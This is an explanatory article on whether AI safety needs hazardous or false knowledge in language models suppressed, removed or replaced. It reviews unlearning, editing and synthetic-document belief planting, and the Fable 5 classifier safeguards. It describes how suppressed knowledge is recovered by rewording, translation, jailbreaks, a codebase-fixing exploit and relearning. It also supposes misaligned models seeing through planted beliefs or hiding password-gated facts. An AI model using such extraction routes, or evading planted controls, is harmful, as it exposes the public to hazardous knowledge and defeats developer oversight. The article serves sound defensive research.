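# When AI safety needs a model's knowledge replaced and when suppression is enough

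## What it means to suppress, remove or replace a fact

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learns many facts from its training text. Its developers sometimes want to change what it has learned, and three of their reasons concern safety. They may want to keep hazardous knowledge, such as steps towards a biological weapon, from people who would misuse it. They may want to plant a false belief, either to test how the model acts when it mistakes a staged situation for a real one or to make a model easier to manage if it might be pursuing aims they didn't intend. Or they may want to update an outdated fact, such as the name of a head of government.

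Suppressing, removing or replacing a fact can each stop a model from giving the old answer when asked directly, but what has changed inside the model may be quite different. In suppression, the model stops giving the answer, but the information remains in its weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model) and someone can bring it back. In removal, the weights no longer carry information about the answer, so nobody can extract it. In replacement, the model uses a new answer as it uses its other knowledge and no longer represents the old answer as true.

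### Where a model keeps a fact

A language model works by predicting which word comes next in a text. Its weights are numbers that start out random. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a program goes through an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. After thousands of cake recipes, the model completes "Preheat the oven to" with "350°F". Each recipe shifted many weights very slightly, so no single weight holds that temperature, and the same weights also serve for bread, chemistry and grammar. Nobody can therefore cleanly pick out the weights to delete. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that deleting information from a model is nothing like deleting an entry from a database.

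The same fact can even depend on different weights when the question takes a different form. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested models on simple facts, such as the capital of France, using open questions, fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. For each fact and format, they searched for a small set of internal components that the model needed to answer correctly. Switching off that set spoiled the answer in that format but left the fact mostly intact in the others. The separation was partial, and the multiple-choice formats overlapped more with the rest. Still, a developer who changes a model's answer to "What is the capital of France?" may leave its answer to the multiple-choice version unchanged.

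A model's output also depends on the prompt, the text it receives. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated facts a model stores from facts it can reliably recall. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it within the Wikipedia passage it came from, and as known only if the model could also answer several differently worded questions about it, including some in the reverse direction. A model may correctly answer that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which band played its first gig there. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts in the test, but without step-by-step reasoning they could not recall 25–33% of them. A failure to answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the fact. Such a failure can be accidental, or a developer can cause it deliberately.

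### One fact in four states

For some experiments in *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models to hold that cakes should be baked at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C). This harmless example is useful for comparing four states a fact can be in: refused, hidden, removed and replaced. The first two are forms of suppression. The descriptions below are of clean cases, but real models can show a mixture of these states.

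There are four ways to test each model. The first is to ask for the temperature directly. The second is to set a task that depends on the temperature without mentioning it. Slocum and colleagues asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment (an oven's heat affects how long it lasts). The third is to press the model to doubt itself, for instance by telling it that its recent training contained a falsehood and that it should answer "according to what you actually believe". The fourth is to train the model further and see what changes.

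Suppose the developers have trained the model to refuse questions about baking. The model still has the fact and can use it. When asked for the temperature, it says that it can't help with baking. When asked for the smart-oven code, it may well write 350°F as the default, because the request looks nothing like the questions it learned to refuse. A user who insists, or who wraps the question in a story, may also get the number. A little further training on ordinary helpful answers can wear the refusal away.

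A model with a hidden fact behaves more like one that never learned it. When asked directly, it replies "I don't know", gives a wrong number, or produces gibberish. The oven code may also come out wrong, although a wording that the developers did not foresee can still bring up 350°F. Because the model has no rival belief, pressing it may or may not bring out the old answer. Further training is more revealing, and Deeb and Roger (2024) explain why in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. Suppose the developers hid a hundred unrelated baking facts, including the cake temperature, and somebody then trains the model to answer ninety of the others correctly. Those ninety answers don't reveal the cake temperature. But the developers hid all hundred facts in the same way, so training that undoes the hiding for ninety can undo it for the other ten, and the model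 goes back to 350°F without anyone having told it the number. Extraction means getting an answer out of information that is still in the weights, as this training does.

If the fact is gone, the same training does not recover it. Formally, the weights after removal would be the same if the true temperature had been a different number. The model can only guess, whether the question is direct or embedded in the oven code, and pressing it does not help. Training it on cookbooks would teach it the temperature again, but this is relearning and is not evidence of what the weights held before.

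A model can use information about how muffins and biscuits bake to make a good guess about cakes, so a correct answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model still has the specific fact. Deeb and Roger restrict their definition to questions that are practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Bogen and colleagues add that users can supply missing information in the prompt, and the model can then reason with it as if it had learned it in training.

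In the replaced state, the model answers 450°F, sets the smart oven to 450°F, writes the bakery's safety rules for that heat and allows for it in the maintenance budget. It still gives 450°F when told that its training contained a falsehood. It may also mention the old number. In a transcript that Slocum and colleagues print, a model describes 350°F as common advice but settles on 450°F. This is compatible with replacement because the model presents 350°F as other people's mistake. Further training on unrelated subjects should disturb the new belief no more than it disturbs any other fact. Training aimed at recovering 350°F may still succeed, however, because a new belief can form without erasing the old information.

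Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how far an implanted fact behaves like ordinary knowledge, both in the model's answers and in its internal activity. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses "belief" to mean that the model behaves as if it believed the fact. The word need not imply anything about inner experience.

### How developers make the change

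Unlearning is training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge. Its simplest form, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse: given a set of texts to forget, it adjusts the weights so that those texts become less probable. This can badly damage the rest of the model, so developers usually add a set of texts to retain and minimise a combined loss,

L = L_forget + λ · L_retain,

where L_forget is the ordinary training loss on the texts to forget with its sign reversed, L_retain penalises damage on the texts to keep, and λ sets the balance between the two. A different method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern whenever the unwanted subject comes up.

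Calling a method "unlearning" does not specify whether it suppresses, removes or replaces a fact, and some methods with that name are not meant to remove it. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), sorts the methods by what their designers intend. Removal-intended methods, chiefly gradient ascent and its variants, are meant to eliminate the knowledge itself. Suppression-intended methods are meant only to make the model behave as if it lacked the knowledge, which it may still encode. This second group includes RMU, training a model to say "I don't know", and training it on plausible wrong answers. Some methods freeze the original weights and train a small add-on module, commonly with LoRA, so the knowledge remains in the original weights whatever the training objective. Ren and colleagues doubt that even the removal-intended methods do more than suppress knowledge.

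Model editing makes a small, targeted change to the weights thought to store one fact. The developer specifies a subject (the best temperature for baking a cake), the old answer (350°F) and the new one (450°F). An algorithm then computes a change to the weights that produces the new answer and disturbs other answers as little as possible. The new answer is usually another fact, but Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, used a refusal, a claim not to know the answer, and so turned editing tools into unlearning tools.

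Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) imitates how the model originally learned its facts. The developers start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which cakes bake at 450°F, including supporting background and consequences. A language model expands this into thousands of documents that treat the claim as true, such as textbook passages, news articles and academic papers. The developers then train the target model on these documents as if they were more pretraining text. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents for each fact, mixed in as many ordinary web pages, and put a marker at the start of each synthetic document. Without these precautions, the model too often brought up the planted fact when answering unrelated questions.

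Pretraining data filtering comes earlier than any of these. Developers remove documents on the unwanted subject from the training text, so the model never learns from them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applies this to knowledge related to biological threats in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers often call retraining from scratch without the unwanted data the "gold standard" of unlearning, but retraining a large model is often prohibitively expensive. Developers also have to decide how much related material to remove. If they remove only cake recipes, the model may infer the baking temperature from muffin recipes, but if they remove everything about baking, it also loses knowledge they meant to keep.

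In prompting, the developer writes a claim ("cakes bake at 450°F") or an instruction ("do not discuss baking") into the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's messages. The weights don't change, so the model still stores 350°F as the baking temperature. A prompted model may use the claim without adopting it as its own, so Sutradhar and Roger score a response as a failure when the model credits its answer to "the provided facts". They also try combining prompting with SDF by training one model on documents about thousands of different false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a tag, in the hope that the model will then adopt any new fact that appears in the tag.

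### Losing one answer and adopting another

Removal concerns how much of the old answer remains in the weights, while replacement concerns how the model uses a new one. Either can happen without the other. A model whose training text never mentioned baking has no 350°F to extract, but it has also learned no other temperature in its place. Another model might use 450°F in every recipe, program and budget while its weights still hold 350°F. The model in the transcript is an example, since it named the old temperature while rejecting it. It may have kept the number from its original training or learned it again from planted documents that dismissed it as outdated. Either way, if a model can argue against an answer that isn't in the prompt, its weights must hold that answer.

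Removing a fact and replacing it are independent, which also explains why papers classify training on false answers differently. Ren and colleagues list it as a suppression method. Deeb and Roger treat it as an unlearning method. They train the model on the wrong options of multiple-choice questions, then test whether the right answers are gone. Slocum and colleagues teach falsehoods through documents and test whether the model believes them. These classifications don't really conflict, because each group uses similar training for a different purpose. But success by one measure doesn't imply success by another. If a model answers 450°F to every question about an oven temperature, and defends that answer, further training may still recover the correct 350°F. A model from which nobody can extract 350°F may have no other temperature in its place.

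## How to set the standard for a use, and a case where suppression can be enough

Whether a developer needs suppression, removal or replacement depends on what the change is for. Four questions help to set the standard:

1. Who would want the old answer back?
2. What can they reach: prompts, further training or the weights themselves?
3. Is one leak the whole harm, or does the harm grow with the error rate?
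4. How long must the change hold, and can the developer withdraw or repair the model?

Attackers will try many ways to recover hazardous knowledge, and they can share whatever works. With a planted false belief, the opponent may be the model itself. If the model is pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend, the truth about its situation could help it. It could notice that the planted claim fits badly with the rest of its knowledge, without needing a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards). No one is trying to recover an outdated fact, such as the name of the previous prime minister, so it returns only by accident, and the developer can test the correction with ordinary questions.

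Which tests are relevant depends on what access someone has to the model. An attacker limited to prompts can reword a question, translate it or put it in a story. *REBEL* (2026) describes a method for searching automatically for such prompts. It sets the strict standard that no wording should reliably bring out the answer if the knowledge is really gone. Deeb and Roger point out that nobody can try every jailbreak, so a model that withstands every one tested may still fail against another. But they consider direct questions an adequate test for leaks in regular use. People who can train the model further have stronger tools, and people who hold the weights can use those tools in private for as long as they like. The model itself normally can't edit its weights, but it uses them in every step of its reasoning, so a fact that no outsider manages to extract could still affect what it does.

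The other two questions are how much harm a single failure does and how long the change must last. Someone who gets a working recipe for a toxin can write it down and keep it, even if the model refuses every later request. Naming the wrong prime minister in one answer does little harm, and later correct answers are still useful. Some changes only have to last for an afternoon of testing, while others have to last for years. A developer who runs a model on its own servers can switch it off or change it, but nobody can recall weights that strangers have downloaded.

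The table below applies the questions to the three safety purposes. Hazardous knowledge has two rows because the answers change once the weights are public. False beliefs also have two, because a belief needed only for a short test has much less to withstand than one that must last.

| Use | Who wants the old answer back | What they can reach | What one leak costs | How long the change must hold, and whether repair is possible | Standard to aim for |
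|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge in a closed model | Attackers | Prompts | Possibly the whole harm | As long as the model is in service; the developer can repair or withdraw it | Suppression, with other safeguards around it |
| Hazardous knowledge in released weights | Attackers | Weights and further training | Possibly the whole harm | For good; nobody can recall the copies | Removal, or something equally hard to undo |
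| False belief for a test | The model under test | Its own knowledge and the test scenario | One spoiled test, or a series of them | Until the test ends; the developer can discard that copy of the model | Replacement that lasts through the test |
| False belief about the model's own situation | The model itself | Its own knowledge and whatever it comes across in use | Possibly the whole benefit | Months or years; repair may be hard once the model has found out | Replacement that survives contrary evidence |
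| Outdated fact | Nobody | Not applicable | One wrong answer | Until the fact changes again; repair is easy | Replacement in ordinary use, with a low error rate |

Repair can be very easy in the last row. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a notice that gives Claude information about events after its training data ends and states that Claude knows of them "only from this notice". Changing such a notice means editing a few sentences.

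### What a leak rate of 0.1% means

Suppose that a model gives the old answer in 0.1% of attempts. If p is the chance of a leak in one attempt and n is the number of attempts, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001, this comes to about 2% for 20 attempts, 63% for 1,000 and over 99% for 5,000. If a single leak does all the harm, the model is fairly safe against someone who gives up after 20 attempts but unsafe against someone who makes 1,000. For an outdated fact, the same rate means only one wrong answer in a thousand.

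Many harmful projects need more than one answer. This helps the defender, but the benefit shrinks as the attacker makes more attempts, so the number of attempts matters as much as the leak rate. If an attacker needs ten separate answers and makes 1,000 attempts at each, the chance of getting all ten is about 1%. With 5,000 attempts at each, it rises to about 93%.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. This is rarely true of real attempts. Suppose one wording in a thousand always brings out the answer and the others never do. The average leak rate is still 0.1%, but someone who tries each wording once is certain to succeed, while someone who picks one at random and sends it a thousand times has only a 0.1% chance. An attacker who learns from failed attempts may also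 do better than the formula predicts.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, drop the assumption of equal chances. They give each query its own probability pᵢ and multiply the chances that each one fails:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

A few queries with high probabilities can then account for most of the risk, and a small test may miss them. Even if every query had the same 0.1% chance of causing a leak, a test of 1,000 queries would find no leaks 37% of the time. Jones and colleagues therefore estimated how likely each test query was to produce the harmful output, even when it hadn't done so. They fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.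 But their simulated attackers didn't adapt to failure, so a determined person could do better than the forecast.

*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how leakage grows with repeated attempts at the same question. A chatbot usually picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Leak@k is the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. If each answer is scored only as a leak or not, it is the chance of at least one leak. On questions about fictitious authors, the best method tested had a leak rate of 0.1% with one answer and 4.1% with 128. If every answer to every question had the same independent 0.1% chance of leaking, the rate with 128 answers would have been about 12%. The gap suggests that the leaks were concentrated in a few questions.

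### Why suppression can be enough in a closed model

A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so users can only send prompts and receive replies. Suppression leaves hazardous knowledge in those weights, but attackers have to prompt the model for it, and the developer can inspect both the prompts and the replies. The developer can then combine refusals, account limits, monitoring and repair as safeguards.

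Refusals, whether from the model or a separate filter, make each attempt less likely to succeed. Account limits reduce the number of attempts. Monitoring is meant to find attackers, which is easier if they have to fail hundreds of times before they succeed. Repair then blocks a successful technique before many people can use it.

Each of these safeguards is weak without the others. If refusals leak on 0.1% of attempts, a patient attacker will eventually succeed. If the developer closes each account after 20 suspicious attempts, an attacker with one account has a 2% chance of success, but an attacker with 50 accounts gets 1,000 attempts and a 63% chance. Monitoring therefore has to connect the accounts, and the developer also needs it to discover what to repair. Even a fast repair can't take back an answer that someone has already received. For suppression to be enough, the safeguards must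 make a harmful success unlikely in the time it takes to notice an attack, but they don't have to prevent every leak.

In June 2026, the AI company Anthropic launched two versions of one underlying model, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), separate AI systems called classifiers check Fable 5's conversations for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. These switches happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

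The arrangement is plainly suppression, because Mythos 5 has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, so one customer can get help from the same weights that another customer is refused. On biology, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities they couldn't find elsewhere.

Such knowledge is worth keeping because people who repair software need to understand how attackers break into it, and vaccine research can involve growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. If Anthropic removed the knowledge from the weights, these people would lose access to it too. With suppression, the company can offer different levels of access to the same model.

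Besides classifiers, Anthropic lists access controls, safety training of the model itself and offline monitoring, which means checking for misuse after the conversation, as parts of the system. At launch the company required all traffic to be kept for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It expected some jailbreaks to succeed, but aimed to make them take enough time and effort that it could stop them before anyone used them at scale.

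### How the safeguards held up

Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, and did not produce a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak would let a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. A narrow jailbreak does much less damage because it unlocks only one behaviour. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic and testers it worked with, and the failure to find a jailbreak in 1,000 hours is weak evidence of what a well-funded state could find in a year.

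The first serious test of withdrawal and repair came within three days. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Such requests are hard to filter because they look like everyday programming work. A classifier and the model's own training might both let the request through for the same reason, so a developer can't multiply their failure rates as if they were independent.

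On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using the two models. The company disagreed with the order but disabled both models for everyone that day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the technique had not exposed any of the model's special abilities. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

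This episode supports the argument about repair, since a developer can withdraw a closed model within hours and change its safeguards in weeks without retraining the model. But Anthropic had to suspend every user because its account controls had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. If as many as 1% of attempts got through, 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. For a more dangerous technique, the developer would also have to notice failed attempts and act on them.

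Stricter safeguards also flag more harmless requests, as the repaired classifier did with coding. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably innocent, so that a harmful one has to look very clearly safe to get through. It can adjust this threshold as the classifiers improve. In August it retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology requests going to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

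The next version kept the same design, with one model and two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* also shows two limits of this design. People who copy models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts, so a limit on each account does little unless the developer can link the accounts. And some business customers could now use the model without Anthropic retaining their data, until a system for storing it on the customers' own infrastructure was ready. The classifiers still check these customers' requests, but Anthropic has less data to search afterwards for signs of a slow attack.

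### Do leaks from unlearned models undermine the argument?

Fable 5's safeguards are largely outside the model, whereas unlearning changes the model itself. Most unlearned models still reveal the knowledge they were meant to lose when somebody asks in the right way. In an early demonstration, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) applied two unlearning methods, RMU and a variant of gradient ascent, to two small open models and tested them on multiple-choice questions about biology and cybersecurity. They tried rewording the questions, translating them, and putting five answered questions on another subject before each one to encourage the model to answer.

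These simple changes raised accuracy by up to 1,750%. That largest relative increase was from 1.0% to 17.8%, on cybersecurity questions translated into Farsi. Both scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options, because the model often gave no usable answer. When it did answer in Farsi, it was right 46.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as the original model. It may have answered mainly the easier questions, but 46.8% is too high for guessing. A clearer case is a model whose biology score fell from 69.6% to 11.7% after unlearning and rose to 39.6% when five answered chemistry questions preceded each question. Much of the knowledge was still there, although these prompts didn't recover all of it.

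An unlearned model can also leak knowledge when the question isn't reworded. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the cause the squeezing effect. A model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and the probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose it says "Bake at 350°F" 70% of the time, "Set the oven to 350" 20% of the time and something wrong the remaining 10%. Unlearning then pushes the first reply down to 1%. If the other replies grow in proportion to their original probabilities, "Set the oven to 350" rises to 66%. The model now rarely gives the sentence it was trained to forget, but it still gives the right temperature about two times out of three.

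Li and colleagues found this in models trained on information about fictitious authors. Before unlearning, one model replied that an author "typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience". Afterwards it replied, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original sentence had fallen from 98% to 6%, so a test that only looked for that sentence would have counted the unlearning as a success. During training, they saw probability shift to other likely replies, usually the ones closest in meaning to the original.

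Their remedy is to find the replies the model is most confident in and train it to avoid those too. On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, this brought accuracy down to 26% in biology and 27% in cybersecurity, close to guessing. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 58% to 54%. For a closed model, the squeezing effect matters mainly for filters. A filter that looks for particular sentences will miss a paraphrase, so it has to judge what a reply means.

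Newer unlearning methods have not solved the problem. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested four methods on 40 questions about two fictitious authors. A second language model rewrote each question, for instance as a role-play or an appeal to academic research, and tried again when an attempt failed. The unlearned models leaked on 73–84% of these adversarial prompts, compared with 87.5% for a model without unlearning. Plain translations leaked in only 2.95% of cases, but Gupta and colleagues measured this differently, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

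The high figures probably overstate what the models retained. Gupta and colleagues used an AI judge to decide what counted as a leak, and it agreed with a human on only seven of ten examples. Two of the three disagreements were wrong answers that the judge counted as leaks. Their printed example of a recovered fact is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could guess from the name.

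Reisizadeh and colleagues' results show how much guessing can matter. With NPO, a popular unlearning method, the leak rate rose from 21% with one answer to 75% with 128. But the rate for a model that had never seen the facts also rose, from 17% to 62%. Only the difference between the two models' rates is good evidence of remaining knowledge. An attacker would also have to work out which of the 128 replies to believe, while the researchers can check each one against the correct answer.

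Even after these corrections, unlearning alone is not a reliable way to keep dangerous knowledge from people who can send unlimited prompts. The results weaken the closed-model argument much less, because the attacker in these experiments could retry freely, with no classifier screening the replies and no one closing accounts. Rewording threatens classifiers too, as Amazon's researchers showed, but a developer who sees the attempts can respond to them.

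The company running a closed model also controls how randomly the model picks its words. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that when they restricted the model to its most probable words, generating more answers hardly increased leaks about the fictitious authors. This restriction makes replies less varied, but it is a useful safeguard. A developer can't impose it on people who run the model themselves.

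Suppression can be enough for a closed model if the developer can detect and stop attacks before attackers get what they need. How much they need depends on the harm. A narrow jailbreak that reproduces what weaker models already offer can wait for a routine repair. If one short answer is enough to cause a catastrophe, repair comes too late, and the developer needs either much lower leak rates or to remove the knowledge. The published tests of Fable 5 make it plausible that suppression is enough for most misuse, but they don't show how well the safeguards would work against a patient attacker with many accounts and requests that look like ordinary research.

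### What ends the case for suppression

The case for suppression is only as strong as the security of the servers, because it fails as soon as someone steals the weights. Classifiers, account limits and monitoring are separate from the weights, so the stolen copy runs without them. The model's trained refusals remain in the copy, but further training can undo them. The developer also can't repair or withdraw the copy.

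Open fine-tuning access has a similar effect even if the developer keeps the weights private. Many developers let customers train a model on their own examples through an online service. In tests described in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a small number of relevant examples fully restored knowledge that unlearning had suppressed. Screening customers' data for hazardous material may not be enough, since Doshi and Stickland restored almost all of the lost accuracy with ordinary web text. *Beyond Forgetting* reports no such recovery from irrelevant examples, so this probably depends on the unlearning method. The developer can still run classifiers on the retrained model's answers, but a customer might train the model to phrase them in a way the classifiers miss. Limiting access to vetted customers and checking the resulting models is easier to defend than open access.

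A later public release is the easiest of the three to foresee. Developers sometimes publish the weights of older models, and a model that was safe behind classifiers for two years loses that protection the day it is released. The risk then depends on how dangerous the knowledge still is and whether people can extract it from the weights. A developer that expects to publish a model should therefore plan to remove the dangerous knowledge before training, while it can still filter the pretraining data.

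## Testing whether hazardous knowledge is gone from released weights

Published weights, like stolen ones, lack the developer's outside safeguards, and further training can undo any safeguards that remain. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already trained thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. The developer can't repair the damage afterwards. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published and which people download over 3 million times a month.

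Further training works so well against suppression because the model usually still has the knowledge. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each neuron (a single number in the model's internal activity) raised or lowered the probability of an answer, before and after unlearning. The neurons that favoured the answer mostly kept their influence, which they should have lost if unlearning had erased the answer. Other neurons had begun to lower the answer's probability, and anything that disrupts their effect can bring the answer back. In one test, gradient ascent had reduced a small model's accuracy on facts about celebrities from 92% to zero. Training it on a tenth of those facts raised its accuracy on the others to 68%, about twice what guessing would give.

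### Extraction and relearning

An attacker with the weights can try extraction, which draws on knowledge the weights still hold, or relearning, which trains the model on outside text. Extraction is impossible if the weights hold nothing about the answer, however much skill or computing power the attacker has. But a model that never knew a subject can still learn it from suitable text. A developer can therefore aim to prevent extraction altogether but can only hope to make relearning harder, and the standard for relearning has to be how much text, computing power or expertise it requires.

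Researchers often count how many training steps an unlearned model needs before it answers correctly again, but this doesn't distinguish recovering hidden knowledge from learning it anew. Deeb and Roger point out that the count has no reliable baseline. If the knowledge returns after 100 steps, it may have been hidden in the model, or the model may have learned it quickly from the text the attacker trained it on. A method that only slows training down would also appear to have removed the knowledge. Deeb and Roger designed their test so that the attacker's text can't contain the answers.

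### How Deeb and Roger test for removal

Their definition of removal is

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

The paper's example is whether the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948 or 1949. Y is the correct answer, treated as if it could have been either year. θ is the model's weights after its original training. These depend on Y, because the training text would have given a different year if the WHO had been founded in 1949. U is the unlearning process, and U(θ) is the resulting weights. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the two years are equally likely before the weights are examined, the mutual information between U(θ) and Y can range from 0 bits (the weights contain no information about the year) to 1 bit (the weights determine the year).

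Suppose two worlds differ only in the year the WHO was founded, and in each world a developer trains a model and then uses unlearning to remove the date. If removal has succeeded, someone given one of the two sets of weights can do no better than guessing at random which world it came from. The weights may still differ because training involves randomness, but not in a way that depends on the year.

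Nobody can run this experiment with real history, so Deeb and Roger estimate the result with a contest. The developer picks a set of independent facts, meaning that nobody could work out one from the rest. A random split divides them into a larger set, T, and a smaller set, V. The developer unlearns all of them. The attacker then gets the unlearned weights and the facts in T, and tries to recover the facts in V. Since T gives no help with V, whatever the attacker recovers must have been in the weights. The best unlearning method leaves the most successful attacker with the lowest accuracy on V.

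As with the hundred hidden baking facts, the attack is to retrain the model on T and then test it on V.

Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and four sets of questions:

- the years of major events in the 20th century
- general knowledge from a standard exam-style benchmark called MMLU, arranged so that T and V shared no subject
- hazardous knowledge from the WMDP benchmark, without questions that overlapped or tested skills
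- the birth years of invented people, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of texts).

For each set, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others, then repeated this with a different 157. They compared three unlearning methods: gradient ascent with a penalty for damaging other knowledge, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The unlearning used ordinary sentences, while the retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, because a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format. In the main comparison, they counted only unlearning after which the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on knowledge it was meant to keep.

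They summarised the results as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T).

The original model gets the same retraining so that practice with the question format doesn't distort the comparison. Suppose it then scores 70% on V, and the unlearned model scores 30% before retraining and 63% after. The recovery rate is 63/70, or 90%.

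This measure stays above zero even when the facts are gone, because a model that guesses among four options scores 25%, which in this example is a recovery rate of 36%. Subtracting the guessing score from both scores gives (63 − 25)/(70 − 25), or 84%, which is a better estimate of how much knowledge came back.

### What the test found

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. On the historical dates, Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on knowledge it was meant to keep fell to 25%, but retraining still recovered much of the knowledge it was meant to forget. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about these results, Roger concludes that current unlearning is much closer to training a model to refuse than to removing information.

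The invented birthdays gave a different result. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. This is close to guessing, since a model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31% accuracy after the same retraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes to a model, which are easier to reverse than what it learns in pretraining. They tried only one such set of facts, so this explanation is tentative. In the popular tests with fictitious authors, researchers also teach the model the facts by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning, so a method that does well on these tests may fail on hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

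High accuracy on V is strong evidence that the information is still in the weights, but low accuracy is weaker evidence that it's gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, recovering T might not help recover V. Roger also worries about a model that recalls hazardous facts only when the prompt contains a password. If its developer had also found a way to make it resist fine-tuning, accuracy on V could be low even though the facts were still in the weights.

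To see how easily the test could miss hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew still contained them. They taught it invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers (the stages through which it processes text) until it got 98% right. Then they made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, while training it to keep others. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly restored it to 83%. The test therefore detected facts that had been hidden fairly selectively, though the setup was artificial.

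### Can a gap in knowledge refill by itself?

A commenter on Roger's post suggested that the test might be too strict. If someone could remove everything about Harry Potter from a model, the removal might leave a Harry Potter-shaped hole. A little training on the books could then make everything "fall into place", and the model would recover far more than it had just read. The test would count the removal as a failure even though the information had been gone.

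Roger replied that such a hole is not obviously safe. If it turns back into knowledge so easily, an attacker or a misaligned model might be able to work out the missing knowledge from its shape. For example, if a developer replaced every fact about Harry Potter with its opposite, anyone who noticed the pattern could recover the truth by reversing the answers.

Roger's reply is convincing for independent facts. A hole whose shape depends on whether the WHO was founded in 1948 or 1949 still carries information about the year, so it doesn't meet the definition. The objection is stronger for connected knowledge. Someone who reads half of a novel can guess a lot about the other half, and training on some parts of virology helps with other parts. Deeb and Roger exclude such cases because they couldn't tell whether training had extracted the knowledge or taught it. Their test can therefore show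 whether a model still holds particular hazardous details, but not whether a developer has removed a broad skill such as programming.

### Unlearning that is harder to reverse

Some newer methods do much better on this test. One is Minor Component Unlearning, which Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. A model's internal activity for each word is a long list of numbers, and across many texts these lists vary mostly along a few dominant directions, which carry patterns that many texts share. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the activity along these directions, and retraining on similar text often reverses more than 90% of the change. Minor Component Unlearning removes the dominant directions from the unlearning objective, so that training has to act on the rest.

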